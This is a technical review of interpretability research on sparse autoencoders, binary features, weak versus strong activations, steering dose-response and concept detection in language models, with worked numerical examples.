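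One of their experiments shows that a poorly explained feature contributes about as much per firing as most well-explained ones. They sorted the binary features in layer 9 by interpretability, divided them into groups that fire about equally often, and ablated one group at a time. The model's loss rose by about the same amount for every group except two, both made up of very interpretable features.

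But this doesn't show where the information in those features came from. To show that it had moved, one would have to train both kinds of dictionary on the same layer and check whether the dense binary features predict the low values of the continuous ones, which nobody seems to have done.

Dense features may also arise because an on/off feature conveys more information when it is on for closer to half of all tokens. At half, it conveys one bit per token, the most it can. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens conveys about 0.08 bits on average. Training a dictionary to rebuild the block's output from $k$ features without magnitudes could therefore favor making some of them frequent, whatever they represent. Some might encode sensible quantities, such as the position and entropy signals that Sun and colleagues found among dense SAE features. An explainer that looks for a common topic would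 then give them low scores even though they aren't ambiguous.

The results for the larger model also count against a general law. With $k = 32$, averaged over four layers, the scores were:

| | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

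Weighting lowers the binary scores, as we would expect if the frequent features are the less interpretable ones, but they stay ahead. These numbers need caution because they come from a single training run. The continuous detection score is also identical with and without weighting, which might be a copying error. Training conditions could well matter too. Quirke and colleagues used a different optimiser for the larger model, and report that binary SAEs nearly collapsed when trained with the optimiser used for most of the small-model experiments. Many of their dictionaries also had large numbers of features that never fire.

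So the small model gives some support to the idea that ambiguity reappears elsewhere, but not to the idea that it always must. Quirke and colleagues "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes", because of the dense features and the worse reconstructions. They propose dictionaries in which some features are binary and others continuous, with the mixture determined during training, reasoning that some concepts come in degrees and others don't.

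### The Binary Autoencoder

If dense features are a side effect of training, it should be possible to discourage them. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, try to do so. Their encoder has no TopK step, and a feature is simply 1 if its score is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Training adds a penalty computed over a batch of activations,

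$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the batch on which feature $i$ is on. A further penalty discourages features from varying together. A feature that is on for 1% of the batch costs 0.07 and one that is on for 37% costs 0.53, the maximum. But the cost then falls again, to 0.14 at 90%, so the penalty discourages middling rates and does little against a feature that is on nearly all the time.

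The binary features have no magnitudes, yet the interpretability test that Cho and colleagues use needs them in order to pick out each feature's most significant tokens. They therefore estimate one from how surprising the bit is:

$$\beta_i = \log_2 |h_i - \bar h_i| .$$

Here $h_i$ is the bit and $\bar h_i$ is the feature's average firing rate. They call the result burstiness, and values closer to zero mean the bit is more surprising.

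| Firing rate | Burstiness when on | Burstiness when off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −6.64 |
| 40% | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| 90% | −3.32 | −0.15 |

Each feature gets one value for on and one for off. Burstiness can therefore rank different features on the same token, with rare ones near the top, but it can't distinguish a passing mention of a concept from a page about it. A feature that is on 90% of the time is more notable when it is off.

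Their main result is that the Binary Autoencoder avoids dense features, which they report on two small Llama models and credit to both the penalty and the rescaling of activity by how informative it is. But if burstiness determines which features count as active, a feature that is on for 90% of tokens will count as active mostly on the 10% where it is off. Some dense features may therefore still be present but no longer be counted as dense, so the result is weaker evidence against Quirke and colleagues than it looks.

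The Binary Autoencoder had more active features than any rival in four of the five layers tested, but its average interpretability was lower than that of TopK dictionaries in all five. In layer 11 of the smaller Llama model, for instance, it had 5,464 active features with an average score of 0.36, against 3,417 and 0.44 for TopK. It produced more features with high scores and more with low ones. Cho and colleagues think the low-scoring features represent complex things that a phrase about the input tokens can't capture. That may be right for some of them, but we would also see this result if ambiguity had moved into many poor features instead of a few dense ones.

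They also expect the method to split continuous attributes, such as the components of a colour, into several on/off features. Their "more-bit decoding" reverses this by combining $C$ neighbouring bits into one graded value before the decoder uses it:

$$h = \frac{\sum_{j=0}^{C-1} 2^j b_j}{2^C-1} .$$

Two bits give the four values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the same layer, going from one bit to two cut the reconstruction loss from 0.0110 to 0.0077, and going to four bits cut it only to 0.0066. Three-quarters of the total improvement came from the second bit, which suggests that recording a feature's strength roughly gives most of the benefit of recording it precisely. The encoder also grows with each added bit, however, so the extra values may not account for all of the improvement. The number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841 between one bit and four, as expected if several on/off features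 had been representing one graded feature.

### Flattening a network's own values

A dictionary can compensate for lost magnitudes by learning different features. The loss is easier to detect if we replace the values inside a network with on and off values and let the network keep computing with them. In OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues do this to check their own explanations. By their standard, an on/off explanation may ignore a feature's magnitude only if the magnitude doesn't matter. To show that it doesn't, one should be able to swap any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent without hurting performance. They take this requirement from a method called causal scrubbing.

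Their models are small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They use 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they search for a circuit, the smallest set of internal values the model needs to do the task well, and hold all other values at their averages. They then pass every value in the circuit through a step function with a lower level $\ell$ and a higher level $r$. Values below the midpoint become $\ell$, and all others become $r$.

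Training sets the two levels separately for each place in the circuit, and the "off" level need not be zero. If the levels are 0.2 and 2.2, the threshold is 1.2, so 0.5 becomes 0.2 and 1.3 becomes 2.2. The function at first leaves values unchanged, then gradually becomes a step function as training proceeds, which gives the levels time to adjust.

The circuits could often still do their tasks when each place in them was limited to two values, but the results were very noisy. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights tended to tolerate this limit better, as did models of the same size with more non-zero weights. Having fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits small and easy to follow, but it apparently also makes their values harder to reduce to two.

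Some values could not easily be reduced to on and off. For example, certain attention channels grow steadily over the course of a text so that the model attends more to recent tokens, and a step function would erase the difference between recent and very recent ones.

*CSP-Atlas* (2026), a later study of a model that OpenAI released with this work, turns the model's neuron outputs into on/off masks. It argues that a threshold isn't "an arbitrary cut through a dense distribution" because most of the outputs are exactly zero for any given input. That is a good argument about where to put the threshold, though it wouldn't apply to most language models. But it doesn't show that all the values above the threshold mean the same thing, and in one of the circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out, they don't.

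### The circuit that counts brackets

Gao and colleagues traced how one of their models decides how many closing brackets to write at the end of a Python list. It should write one for a simple list and two for a list within a list.

An early layer marks each opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks by weighting all the tokens so far about equally. It writes the average into a single channel, whose magnitude represents how deeply the lists are nested. Two layers later, another head compares that magnitude with a fixed quantity known as an attention sink. If the magnitude is too small, nearly all of the head's attention goes to the sink and the head outputs little. If it is large enough, the head's output indicates a nested list and the model writes two brackets.

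Suppose the mark is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 on any other token. After 20 tokens, the channel is 0 outside a list, 1/20 = 0.05 inside a simple list, and 2/20 = 0.10 inside a nested list. A threshold of 0.075 separates simple lists from nested ones. The model needs this distinction, and a description that counted the channel as on whenever it was above zero would miss it.

Because the channel holds an average, its value also falls as the text gets longer. If the inner list runs on until the text is 40 tokens long, the channel falls to 2/40 = 0.05, the value that meant a simple list before. Given this circuit, the model should then write one closing bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists, and that its errors follow the falling value of the channel. Similarly capable ordinary transformers make it too. The reverse mistake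 should also occur, because an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list raises the channel from 1/20 to 2/20. A comment of this kind did make the model write two closing brackets.

The channel stays on throughout, so knowing only whether it is on would not explain either mistake. Using three levels instead of two would help with texts of similar length, but the levels shrink as the text grows, so no fixed set would work for all texts. The value also has to be the right size for the head that reads it. A layer between the two heads amplifies the channel, and when Gao and colleagues removed that layer to simplify the circuit, they had to scale up the original value to compensate.

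After the comparison with the sink, though, magnitude matters much less. The result is close to a yes or no, and later layers need only that distinction. A single circuit can therefore contain both a channel that an on/off description badly distorts and one that it fits well, and we can't tell them apart without following the values through the network.

### Why good classification isn't enough

Setting every active feature to 1 can change the answers' scores without changing which answer ranks first. Two other results seem to show that magnitude hardly matters, but both measure only whether the right answer ranks first. Suppose answer A's score is the sum of two features and answer B's score is a third. With values of 3, 0.6 and 2, A wins by 3.6 to 2, and it still wins by 2 to 1 if we set all three to 1. With values of 0.2, 0.2 and 3, B wins by 3 to 0.4, but A wins by 2 to 1 after the same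 change. A test made up mostly of cases like the first would show almost no loss of accuracy.

The older result concerns image recognition. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, took a standard image network and set each internal response to 1 if it was above zero and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a new linear classifier on the result to recognise 20 kinds of object. The scores are mean average precision, in per cent:

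| Layer | Responses above zero | Full values | On/off values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Fifth convolutional | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| First fully connected | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Second fully connected | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 |

The last two layers, which are fully connected, lose almost none of their score when magnitudes are replaced with on and off values. The first layer loses more than a quarter of its score, probably because nearly all of its responses are above zero, so knowing that one is on provides little information. Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that magnitude is largely unimportant is therefore too strong for the earlier layers.

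Even in the last layers, the network never ran on the on/off values. The new classifier was trained on them, so it could adapt to whatever information was left. If three units respond to the same edge with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, the number that are on roughly indicates how strong the edge is. Thousands of on/off values can preserve a lot of information about magnitude in this way, so a classifier that does well on them may still be using magnitude.

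Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, took a language model's final activation, just before the model turns it into next-token predictions, and replaced each number in it with +1 or −1 according to its sign. This differs from setting dictionary features to on or off, because it changes the individual entries of the activation and neither value means "off". The researchers checked whether the model's original top-ranked token was still first, or at least among the top five, on 200 prompts per model.

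| Model | Still first | Still in top 5 | In top 5, using the 800 largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 93.5% | 93% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 52% | 80% | 89% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 42% | 67% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.5% | 55.5% | 75.5% |

The abstract's figure of 56% to 94% comes from the middle column. It is impressive for a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and shuffling the signs reduced it to zero. But the prediction changed in 35% to 63.5% of cases. Magnitude evidently still carries information, because in three of the four models the signs work much better if one keeps only the 800 entries that were originally largest. Flattening gives an entry of 0.01 and an entry of 10 the same size of 1, so it enlarges weak entries as well as shrinking strong ones. Leaving out the small entries avoids some of that damage.

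Nalagatla and colleagues hold that signs carry the content and magnitudes carry its strength. They trained toy networks that squeeze many artificial features into 5 or 20 numbers. The signs alone identified 88% to 100% of the features that the network represented, as many as the network's own decoder did. They were much less useful for recovering how much of each feature was present, and reconstructions from them retained only 44% to 70% of the variance that the full values explained.

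These tests use the final activation, so no later layers have to compute with the on/off values. This matters in cases like the bracket circuit, where a classifier given only whether the depth channel was above zero could learn to tell code inside a list from code outside one. It might score very well, even though the model uses the channel's size to choose the next token.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing what the network uses. They corrupted a word in the prompt, which lowered the probability of the right answer. Then, at one early layer, they combined the signs from the uncorrupted run with the magnitudes from the corrupted one and let the model continue. Across eight models, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability, so the exact magnitudes for that word evidently mattered little to these answers. But the model itself had produced the substitute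 magnitudes, and large entries probably stayed large and small ones small. Using them is therefore a much gentler change than setting every entry to 1.

Fine-tuning can also teach a network to work without magnitudes. Quirke and colleagues cite earlier work by Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, who inserted layers of sparse on/off codes into language models and fine-tuned the models to work with them. The resulting features were highly interpretable and could be used to steer the model. But because fine-tuning changes the model, we can't infer from its success how much the original relied on magnitude.

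## What weak activations do to the model's output

Binarising a network changes its strong and weak values at the same time, so it can't show what the weak ones contribute. Deleting only the weak values tests this more directly. Researchers have also tried the reverse, adding a small amount of a direction to the activations and watching how the output changes.

### Value times sensitivity

Let $F$ be some number that we read from the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and suppose a feature with direction $\mathbf{d}$ has the value $f$ on a token. Deleting the feature subtracts $f\mathbf{d}$ from the activation $\mathbf{x}$. If this change is small enough for $F$ to behave like a straight line, then

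$$F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x}-f\mathbf{d}) \approx f \times (\mathbf{d}\cdot\nabla F).$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ lists how fast $F$ changes with each number in the activation. The dot product $\mathbf{d}\cdot\nabla F$ is therefore the change in $F$ per unit of the feature, which is the output's sensitivity to that feature. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive this rule for SAE features in *Beyond Input Activations*. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the sensitivity to every feature at once.

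| | Value | Sensitivity | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feature | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Strong feature | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The weak feature's activation is a fifteenth of the strong one's, but its effect is more than three times as large, so ranking them by magnitude would put them in the wrong order. The straight-line approximation is also less accurate for larger changes, so the rule should be most dependable for weak activations.

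Small effects can add up. If fifty features each raise $F$ by 0.02, together they raise it by 1.0, though the effects would cancel if half of the features lowered it by 0.02 instead. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a modest example from an image classifier. Suppressing a feature only where it was strongest in the picture had almost no effect, but suppressing it everywhere lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.098 over eight features. Suppressing random features everywhere did almost nothing.

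A feature's sensitivity can vary. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four language models and wrote the first-order effect of a direction on a concept's words as a product of three factors. Capacity is how much the output changes when the activation moves along the direction. Alignment is whether that change favours the concept's words over others. Responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability those words already have, so it is 0.5 when $P$ is 50% and about 0.03 when $P$ is 0.1%. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept.

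They also found that the output is sensitive to few directions at a time, effectively 23 to 47 out of several thousand, and that these directions vary with the text. The same weak activation could therefore affect the output in one sentence but not in another.

### Deleting everything below a cut-off

In 2024, researchers tried deleting weak activations in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the small model in which Wright and Sharkey had measured shrinkage. If 20 features were on for a token in their L1 dictionaries, roughly the five strongest fitted the text reasonably well and the rest fitted it less and less. They compared several ways of removing weak values, including a separate cut-off for each feature, and a single global cut-off worked best. It halved L0 and raised cross-entropy loss by about 0.08 nats, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 8% less probability on a geometric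 average.

To test whether the dictionary was using its weak values to copy noise, researchers deleted those values. If it was, the reconstruction should have become worse while the model's predictions stayed the same. Both got worse, which counts against the idea that weak values only model noise. Some of the deleted values could still have been noise, since the cut-off removed a great many at once. A comparison with random changes of the same size would also help, because later layers may tolerate few changes of any kind.

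The measured effect of deleting a weak feature on the model's output is probably too small because of shrinkage. The L1 penalty has already removed part of the feature from the reconstruction, so deleting it removes only the remainder.

However, some of these weak values were avoidable. The researchers also trained dictionaries with a penalty on the square roots of the feature values, which discourages small values more and large values less than a penalty on the values themselves. At most sparsity levels, this gave better predictions for the same number of active features per token (L0), but it did worse at around 15. In one comparison, the median active value rose from 0.28 to 0.43. A dictionary can evidently carry some of the same information in fewer, stronger features.

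### Keeping only the strongest features

One result from circuit analysis suggests that strong activations matter more than weak ones. Researchers took a dictionary with about 50 active features, kept only the ten strongest on each prompt, and compared it with a dictionary trained to have ten active features. On the single task they tested, the cut-down dictionary did better and its features seemed easier to interpret. This doesn't show that the other 40 features were useless, because the comparison was with a different dictionary, not with the full set of 50. The dictionary trained to have ten may have had worse directions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 is too low.

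How many features the model needs depends on the prompt. In another small experiment, an attention head attended to "Mary" and not to "John", and the three strongest features were enough to preserve this. When "Martha" replaced "John", more than three were needed. Presumably the strongest features represent something Mary and Martha have in common, and weaker ones represent the difference between them. If so, weak activations matter most when the model has to make a fine distinction, and a test with easily distinguished alternatives would not show their effect.

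The best deletion evidence against weak values comes from Shu and colleagues. They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct and a dictionary of 131,000 features at layer 9, and had the model answer questions about short passages. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly to begin with. They then ranked the features by average value over the prompt and deleted about 51 from the bottom or the top of the ranking, which is half the number active on the last token. They repeated this with a ranking by value times sensitivity. The figures are the percentage of answers that still matched exactly:

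| Features deleted | Ranked by value | Ranked by value times sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 51 from the bottom | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| 51 from the top | 53.4 | 30.6 |
| 10 from the top | 91.8 | 51.2 |

Deleting the weakest features changed fewer than 2% of the answers, but those features may have been extremely weak. The ranking includes every feature with a positive average activation over the prompt, and a passage of about 120 words probably activates far more features than the 103 or so that are active on its last token. The bottom 51 may therefore have been weakly active on only a token or two. The two bottom lists shared almost no features (0.3%), and deleting either had little effect, so many features seem dispensable.

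Exact match is a forgiving measure too. If the right answer falls from 90% to 60% probability, the model still gives it.

The results for the top-ranked features are evidence against ranking by magnitude. Only 18% of the strongest features were also among those with the highest product of value and sensitivity, and the difference between the two lists grew in later layers. At layer 31, deleting the strongest features left 69.5% of answers intact, while deleting those with the highest product left 6.5%. Most of the influential features were therefore not among the strongest, but they may have been moderately strong rather than weak.

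### Strong activations with no effect

In attention layers, a large activation can have no effect on the model's output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use. They define "active" in two ways. A piece's activation is how strongly the current input interacts with it. Its causal importance runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a separate network, trained so that pieces with an importance of 0 can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

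One piece has a high activation on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but it's usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. The model uses this piece in "it was lovely", for example, but in "he was excited" the piece is highly active and makes no difference to the output.

The piece belongs to the query side of an attention layer, which determines what a token looks for in the earlier text. It affects the output only through a matching piece on the key side, which determines what each earlier token offers. The pair contributes

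$$q \times s \times k$$

to the attention score, where $q$ is the query piece's activation on the verb, $k$ is the key piece's activation on the earlier word and $s$ is how well the two pieces fit. Suppose $s = 0.5$. If $q = 6$ but no earlier word activates the key piece, the contribution is 0. If $q = 1$ and $k = 4$, it is 2. The sensitivity to the query piece is $s \times k$, so no value of $q$ can make up for a missing key.

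Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how much small causal importances matter. The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats. The loss is 2.94 when they keep every piece with an importance above 0 and 2.95 when they keep only those above 0.1, so pieces with importances between 0 and 0.1 reduce the loss very little on average. This isn't evidence about weak activations, though, because a piece with a low activation may have a high importance.

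### Massive activations

Some models' activations contain a few extremely large values on certain tokens, called massive activations. In the middle layers, these can put most of the variation between activations along a single direction (97% in GPT-2). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, took the 50 GPT-2 features whose deletion did the most damage and split each feature's contribution into a part along that direction and the rest. They deleted one feature at a time and added up the 50 increases in loss. The total was 4.834 nats when they deleted whole features, 0.055 (about 1% as much) when they deleted only the parts along the dominant direction, and 4.713 when they deleted only the rest.

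Deleting one feature's share of the dominant direction leaves all the other shares in place, so a small effect doesn't show that the direction is inert. When Delisle and Tan deleted the shares of the top 50 features together in Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose by 4.433 nats, whereas the increases from deleting them separately had added up to only 0.276. The loss barely changes when a little of this direction is missing, but the model depends heavily on having most of it. An activation can therefore look inert when researchers test it in small pieces, and the sum of the separate effects can be far below the effect of deleting the pieces together.

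The damage from deleting the other parts has a different cause. Suppose an activation is (2.8, 0), and a dictionary rebuilds it from two features with directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with a value of 5. The second coordinates cancel:

$$5\,(0.28,\ 0.96) + 5\,(0.28,\ -0.96) = (2.8,\ 0).$$

Deleting one of the two features leaves (1.4, −4.8) or (1.4, 4.8), an error of length 5, while deleting both gives an error of only 2.8. Most of the error from deleting one feature comes from the other's second component, which is no longer cancelled and was never in the model's activation. Delisle and Tan show that TopK dictionaries can rebuild a dominant direction in infinitely many ways like this. The older L1 penalty discourages such solutions because the two feature values add up to 10, while a single aligned feature would need only 2.8. The penalty therefore prevents some large values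 that have no meaning by themselves, though it also shrinks weak ones.

The choice of replacement value also matters. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on GPT-2 from different random starts and checked how many of the top 50 features in one, ranked by importance, had a counterpart in another. Only 5.5% did when they measured importance by setting a feature to zero, compared with 83% when they swapped each non-zero value for another non-zero value of the same feature. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping non-zero values gave only 27.5%, so this method doesn't always produce high agreement between dictionaries.

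This confound should mostly exaggerate the importance of strong features. If feature directions have length one, deleting a feature with a value of 0.2 moves the activation by only 0.2, regardless of what the feature was cancelling, while deleting one with a value of 5 can move the activation to a point it never reaches in normal use. This may explain some of the contrast between strong and weak features in Shu and colleagues' experiment.

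### Whether activations can identify the features that matter

Researchers often choose features for a behaviour by a discovery score, which measures how closely a feature's activations go along with that behaviour across prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask whether such scores determine what happens when someone edits the feature. They define the effect of a small edit as

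$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta \cdot \nabla F\big],$$

the average over prompts of the edit $\Delta$ times the gradient. For a deletion, $\Delta$ is $-f\mathbf{d}$, so this is the value-times-sensitivity rule with a minus sign.

They prove that activations and outputs alone generally don't determine $\alpha$. Suppose natural prompts only produce activations with two equal numbers, $(x, x)$, and the output always equals $x$. The model might be using the first number, the second, or the average of the two. All three fit the data equally well, so no score computed from the data can distinguish them. But raising only the first number by 1 would change the output by 1, 0 or 0.5, respectively. Anyone with access to the model's weights can find out which it uses by computing the gradient.

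Their main theorem compares $\alpha$ with the change $\rho$ that a linear probe predicts for the same edit. The gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e .$$

The term $s$ arises because the probe fits one slope across all prompts, while the output may follow a curve. The term $c$ covers whatever varies with the feature in natural text but doesn't change when someone edits the feature alone. In the example with two equal numbers, a probe on the first number predicts a change of 1. If the model uses only the second number, the true change is 0 and the whole gap is $c$.

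The term $e$ matters most for weak activations. It appears when the size of the edit and the sensitivity vary together. Suppose a feature has a value of 0 in nine prompts and 2 in a tenth, and the output's sensitivity to it is 0 in those nine and 5 in the tenth. The average value is 0.2 and the average sensitivity is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives an effect of 0.1, but the actual average effect is $2\times 5/10 = 1$. A feature that rarely fires can therefore have a low average value and still have a large effect on the output when it does fire.

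Guo and colleagues tested the difference on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They moved activations along feature directions by a quarter of the score's usual spread, and $\alpha$ predicted the resulting change almost perfectly. The changes were typically less than 1% of what the probes implied. When they deleted single features, the gradient predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes. The probes scored so low partly because they read only the last token. They therefore predict no effect for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong.

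In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed that probability. Deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

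Because the experiments didn't sort features by strength, they show only that a low discovery score is no reason to think a feature does nothing, not that weak features in particular have large effects. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) similarly found that features that fired rarely were more likely to affect the output in Gated dictionaries and two kinds of ReLU dictionary. The relationship was reversed in TopK dictionaries. The paper attributes this to the TopK selection rule, which ties how often a feature fires to how large its values are.

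### Adding a little of a direction

Dose-response experiments vary the strength of an intervention and record how the output changes. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse steering, which adds a concept's direction, multiplied by a dose $\alpha$, to the model's activations. In their simplified model, the total probability of the concept's words rises along an S-shaped curve as the dose increases. The probabilities of most individual words rise, peak and then fall, as a few words take up most of the probability at high doses. They found mostly the same patterns in eleven language models.

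The average loss behaves differently. For a perfectly trained model, they prove that close to zero it grows with the square of the dose:

$$\Delta\text{loss} \approx K\alpha^2 .$$

For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and the model gives heads 50%, the best possible prediction. Moving the prediction to 51% lowers the loss by 0.0198 nats on heads and raises it by 0.0202 on tails. These nearly cancel, so the average loss rises by only 0.0002. Moving the prediction to 60% raises the average loss by 0.0204, about 100 times as much for a change ten times as large.

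The same reasoning applies to small deletions, because the extra loss of a perfectly trained model is the KL divergence between its old and new predictions. Suppose ten weak features each shift the prediction by one percentage point in the same direction. Deleting them one at a time would increase the loss by a total of about 0.002 nats, while deleting them together would increase it by about 0.02. A tiny change in average loss is therefore poor evidence that a weak feature does nothing. Real models aren't perfectly trained, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted U-shape around zero in all their models. Shafran and Geva also found that a quadratic formula closely predicted the KL divergence for steps of widely varying size.

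By the same arithmetic, the 0.08 nats in the Pythia-70M experiment is equivalent to moving a 50% prediction to about 69%. The damage may have been spread over many tokens or concentrated in a few, and the average doesn't show which. For example, a loss of 8 nats on one token in a hundred also averages to 0.08. The difference is important to someone monitoring a model for rare events.

Sampled text can hide small effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's words can become more likely but still be too unlikely for the model to produce, so a curve based on sampled text looks flat at low steering strengths. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports steady dose-response curves with a point where the model's behaviour flips. Below that point, the probabilities may already be shifting, but not enough to change the most likely answer.

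Steering a model more strongly can eventually weaken the effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored how strongly a model's answers expressed various personality traits. As steering strength increased, the scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while the answers became steadily less coherent. A feature that fails to steer the model at high strength may therefore still affect its output at low strength.

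Most steering experiments also differ from a natural weak activation because they add the same vector at every token. Guo and colleagues' small steps are more realistic, since they change only the last token's activation and keep it within its usual range. The output changed in proportion to the step, with no sign of a minimum size below which steps had no effect. At five times a feature's highest observed value, the response was usually no longer proportional, so results from extreme steering, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, can't simply be scaled down to predict the effects of faint activations.

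### How strong the case is

Weak activations, taken together, very probably affect what a model writes. The Pythia-70M experiment supports this directly, and the Mary and Martha example suggests where that effect matters. There is much less evidence that a typical weak activation matters. Shu and colleagues could delete dozens of the weakest features with little harm, and the value-times-sensitivity rule implies only that a small value can have a large effect if the sensitivity is high. How often that happens among weak features is unclear, because the studies that measured sensitivity didn't report it separately for weak and strong values.

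Reconstruction error limits all the deletion results. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction damages the model before researchers delete anything, and a concept missing from the dictionary can't show up as a weak value. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Guo and colleagues avoid the initial damage by adding their edits to the original activation, which preserves whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

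That approach would also allow a better test of weak values. Researchers could take a current JumpReLU or BatchTopK dictionary, keep its reconstruction error, and delete only the values just above the firing thresholds. They could compare the damage to the model's output with that from random changes of the same size, and report the largest damage on single tokens as well as the average. Removing the scores just below the thresholds in the same way would show whether the model uses information in scores that the dictionary sets to zero.

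## Detecting labelled concepts from the strongest activations

Ignoring weak activations is easiest to justify when the goal is only to detect a concept. A weak score may affect the model's output but be useless for detection, because it is just as common in texts without the concept. Goldberg and colleagues tested how well a detector works using only the highest scores, on pictures and texts labelled to show where each concept occurs.

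### Most concept tokens don't stand out

One of their pictures shows a dog reflected in a car mirror. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which takes both pictures and text as input, splits a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. The region that scores high for "animal" also scores fairly high for "person", though the picture contains no person. Many patches of the car score no higher for "car" than the background does. But a few car patches score extremely high for "car", and no patch scores extremely high for "person".

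To measure this more generally, Goldberg and colleagues collected two sets of scores for each concept. The in-concept scores come from tokens inside the labelled regions. The out-of-concept scores come only from pictures or texts that lack the concept, because attention can carry information about a concept from labelled tokens to their neighbours.

The out-of-concept scores form a rough bell curve around zero. In early layers, the in-concept scores mostly overlap with this curve. In later layers, more of them exceed its 98th percentile, a threshold that only 2% of out-of-concept tokens exceed. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labels for materials such as wood and metal, the share of in-concept tokens above this threshold levelled off at about 40% in the middle layers, so even at the best layer, around 60% of the tokens that show a material did not exceed it. The shares for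 text were generally lower.

Most pictures that contained a concept had at least one token above the 98th percentile, but many pictures without the concept will have one too. If a picture had 100 patches with independent scores, the chance that none of them exceeded the 98th percentile would be $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, so the detector would wrongly flag 87% of the pictures without the concept. Neighbouring patches aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a detector that relies on a single token still needs a higher threshold.

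### How attention could produce a few very high scores

Goldberg and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to attention heads that read and write the same direction. A head of this kind makes tokens with high scores for a concept attend to each other, then adds more of the concept to them. With $v$ as the concept's direction, they assume that two matrices describing the head have the form

$$A = \gamma\, v v^\top + E_A, \qquad C = \lambda\, v v^\top + E_C .$$

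The matrix $A$ determines where each token attends, and $C$ determines what it copies from there. The positive numbers $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ measure how strongly the concept drives each step, and $E_A$ and $E_C$ cover everything else the head does. A further term covers the rest of the layer. If all these extra terms are zero, the score $s_i$ of token $i$ changes from one layer to the next by

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}} .$$

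Each token's new score is its old score plus $\lambda$ times a weighted average of all the scores. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. A high-scoring token attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so its average is higher and its score increases more.

Suppose there are ten tokens, eight of which score 0, one 1 and one 2, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$:

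| Old score | Weighted average | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (eight tokens) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.573 | 1.573 |
| 2 | 0.966 | 2.966 |

The gap between the background and the middle token has grown by 27%, and the gap between the middle token and the top one by 39%. In general, a gap $\Delta$ between two tokens becomes

$$\Delta^{\text{new}} = (1 + \lambda\gamma \bar V)\,\Delta ,$$

where $\bar V$ is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention and averaged over the range between the two tokens. Gaps at the top grow fastest as long as the scores, weighted in the same way, are skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. The theory therefore explains how an existing skew gets sharper, but not where the skew comes from.

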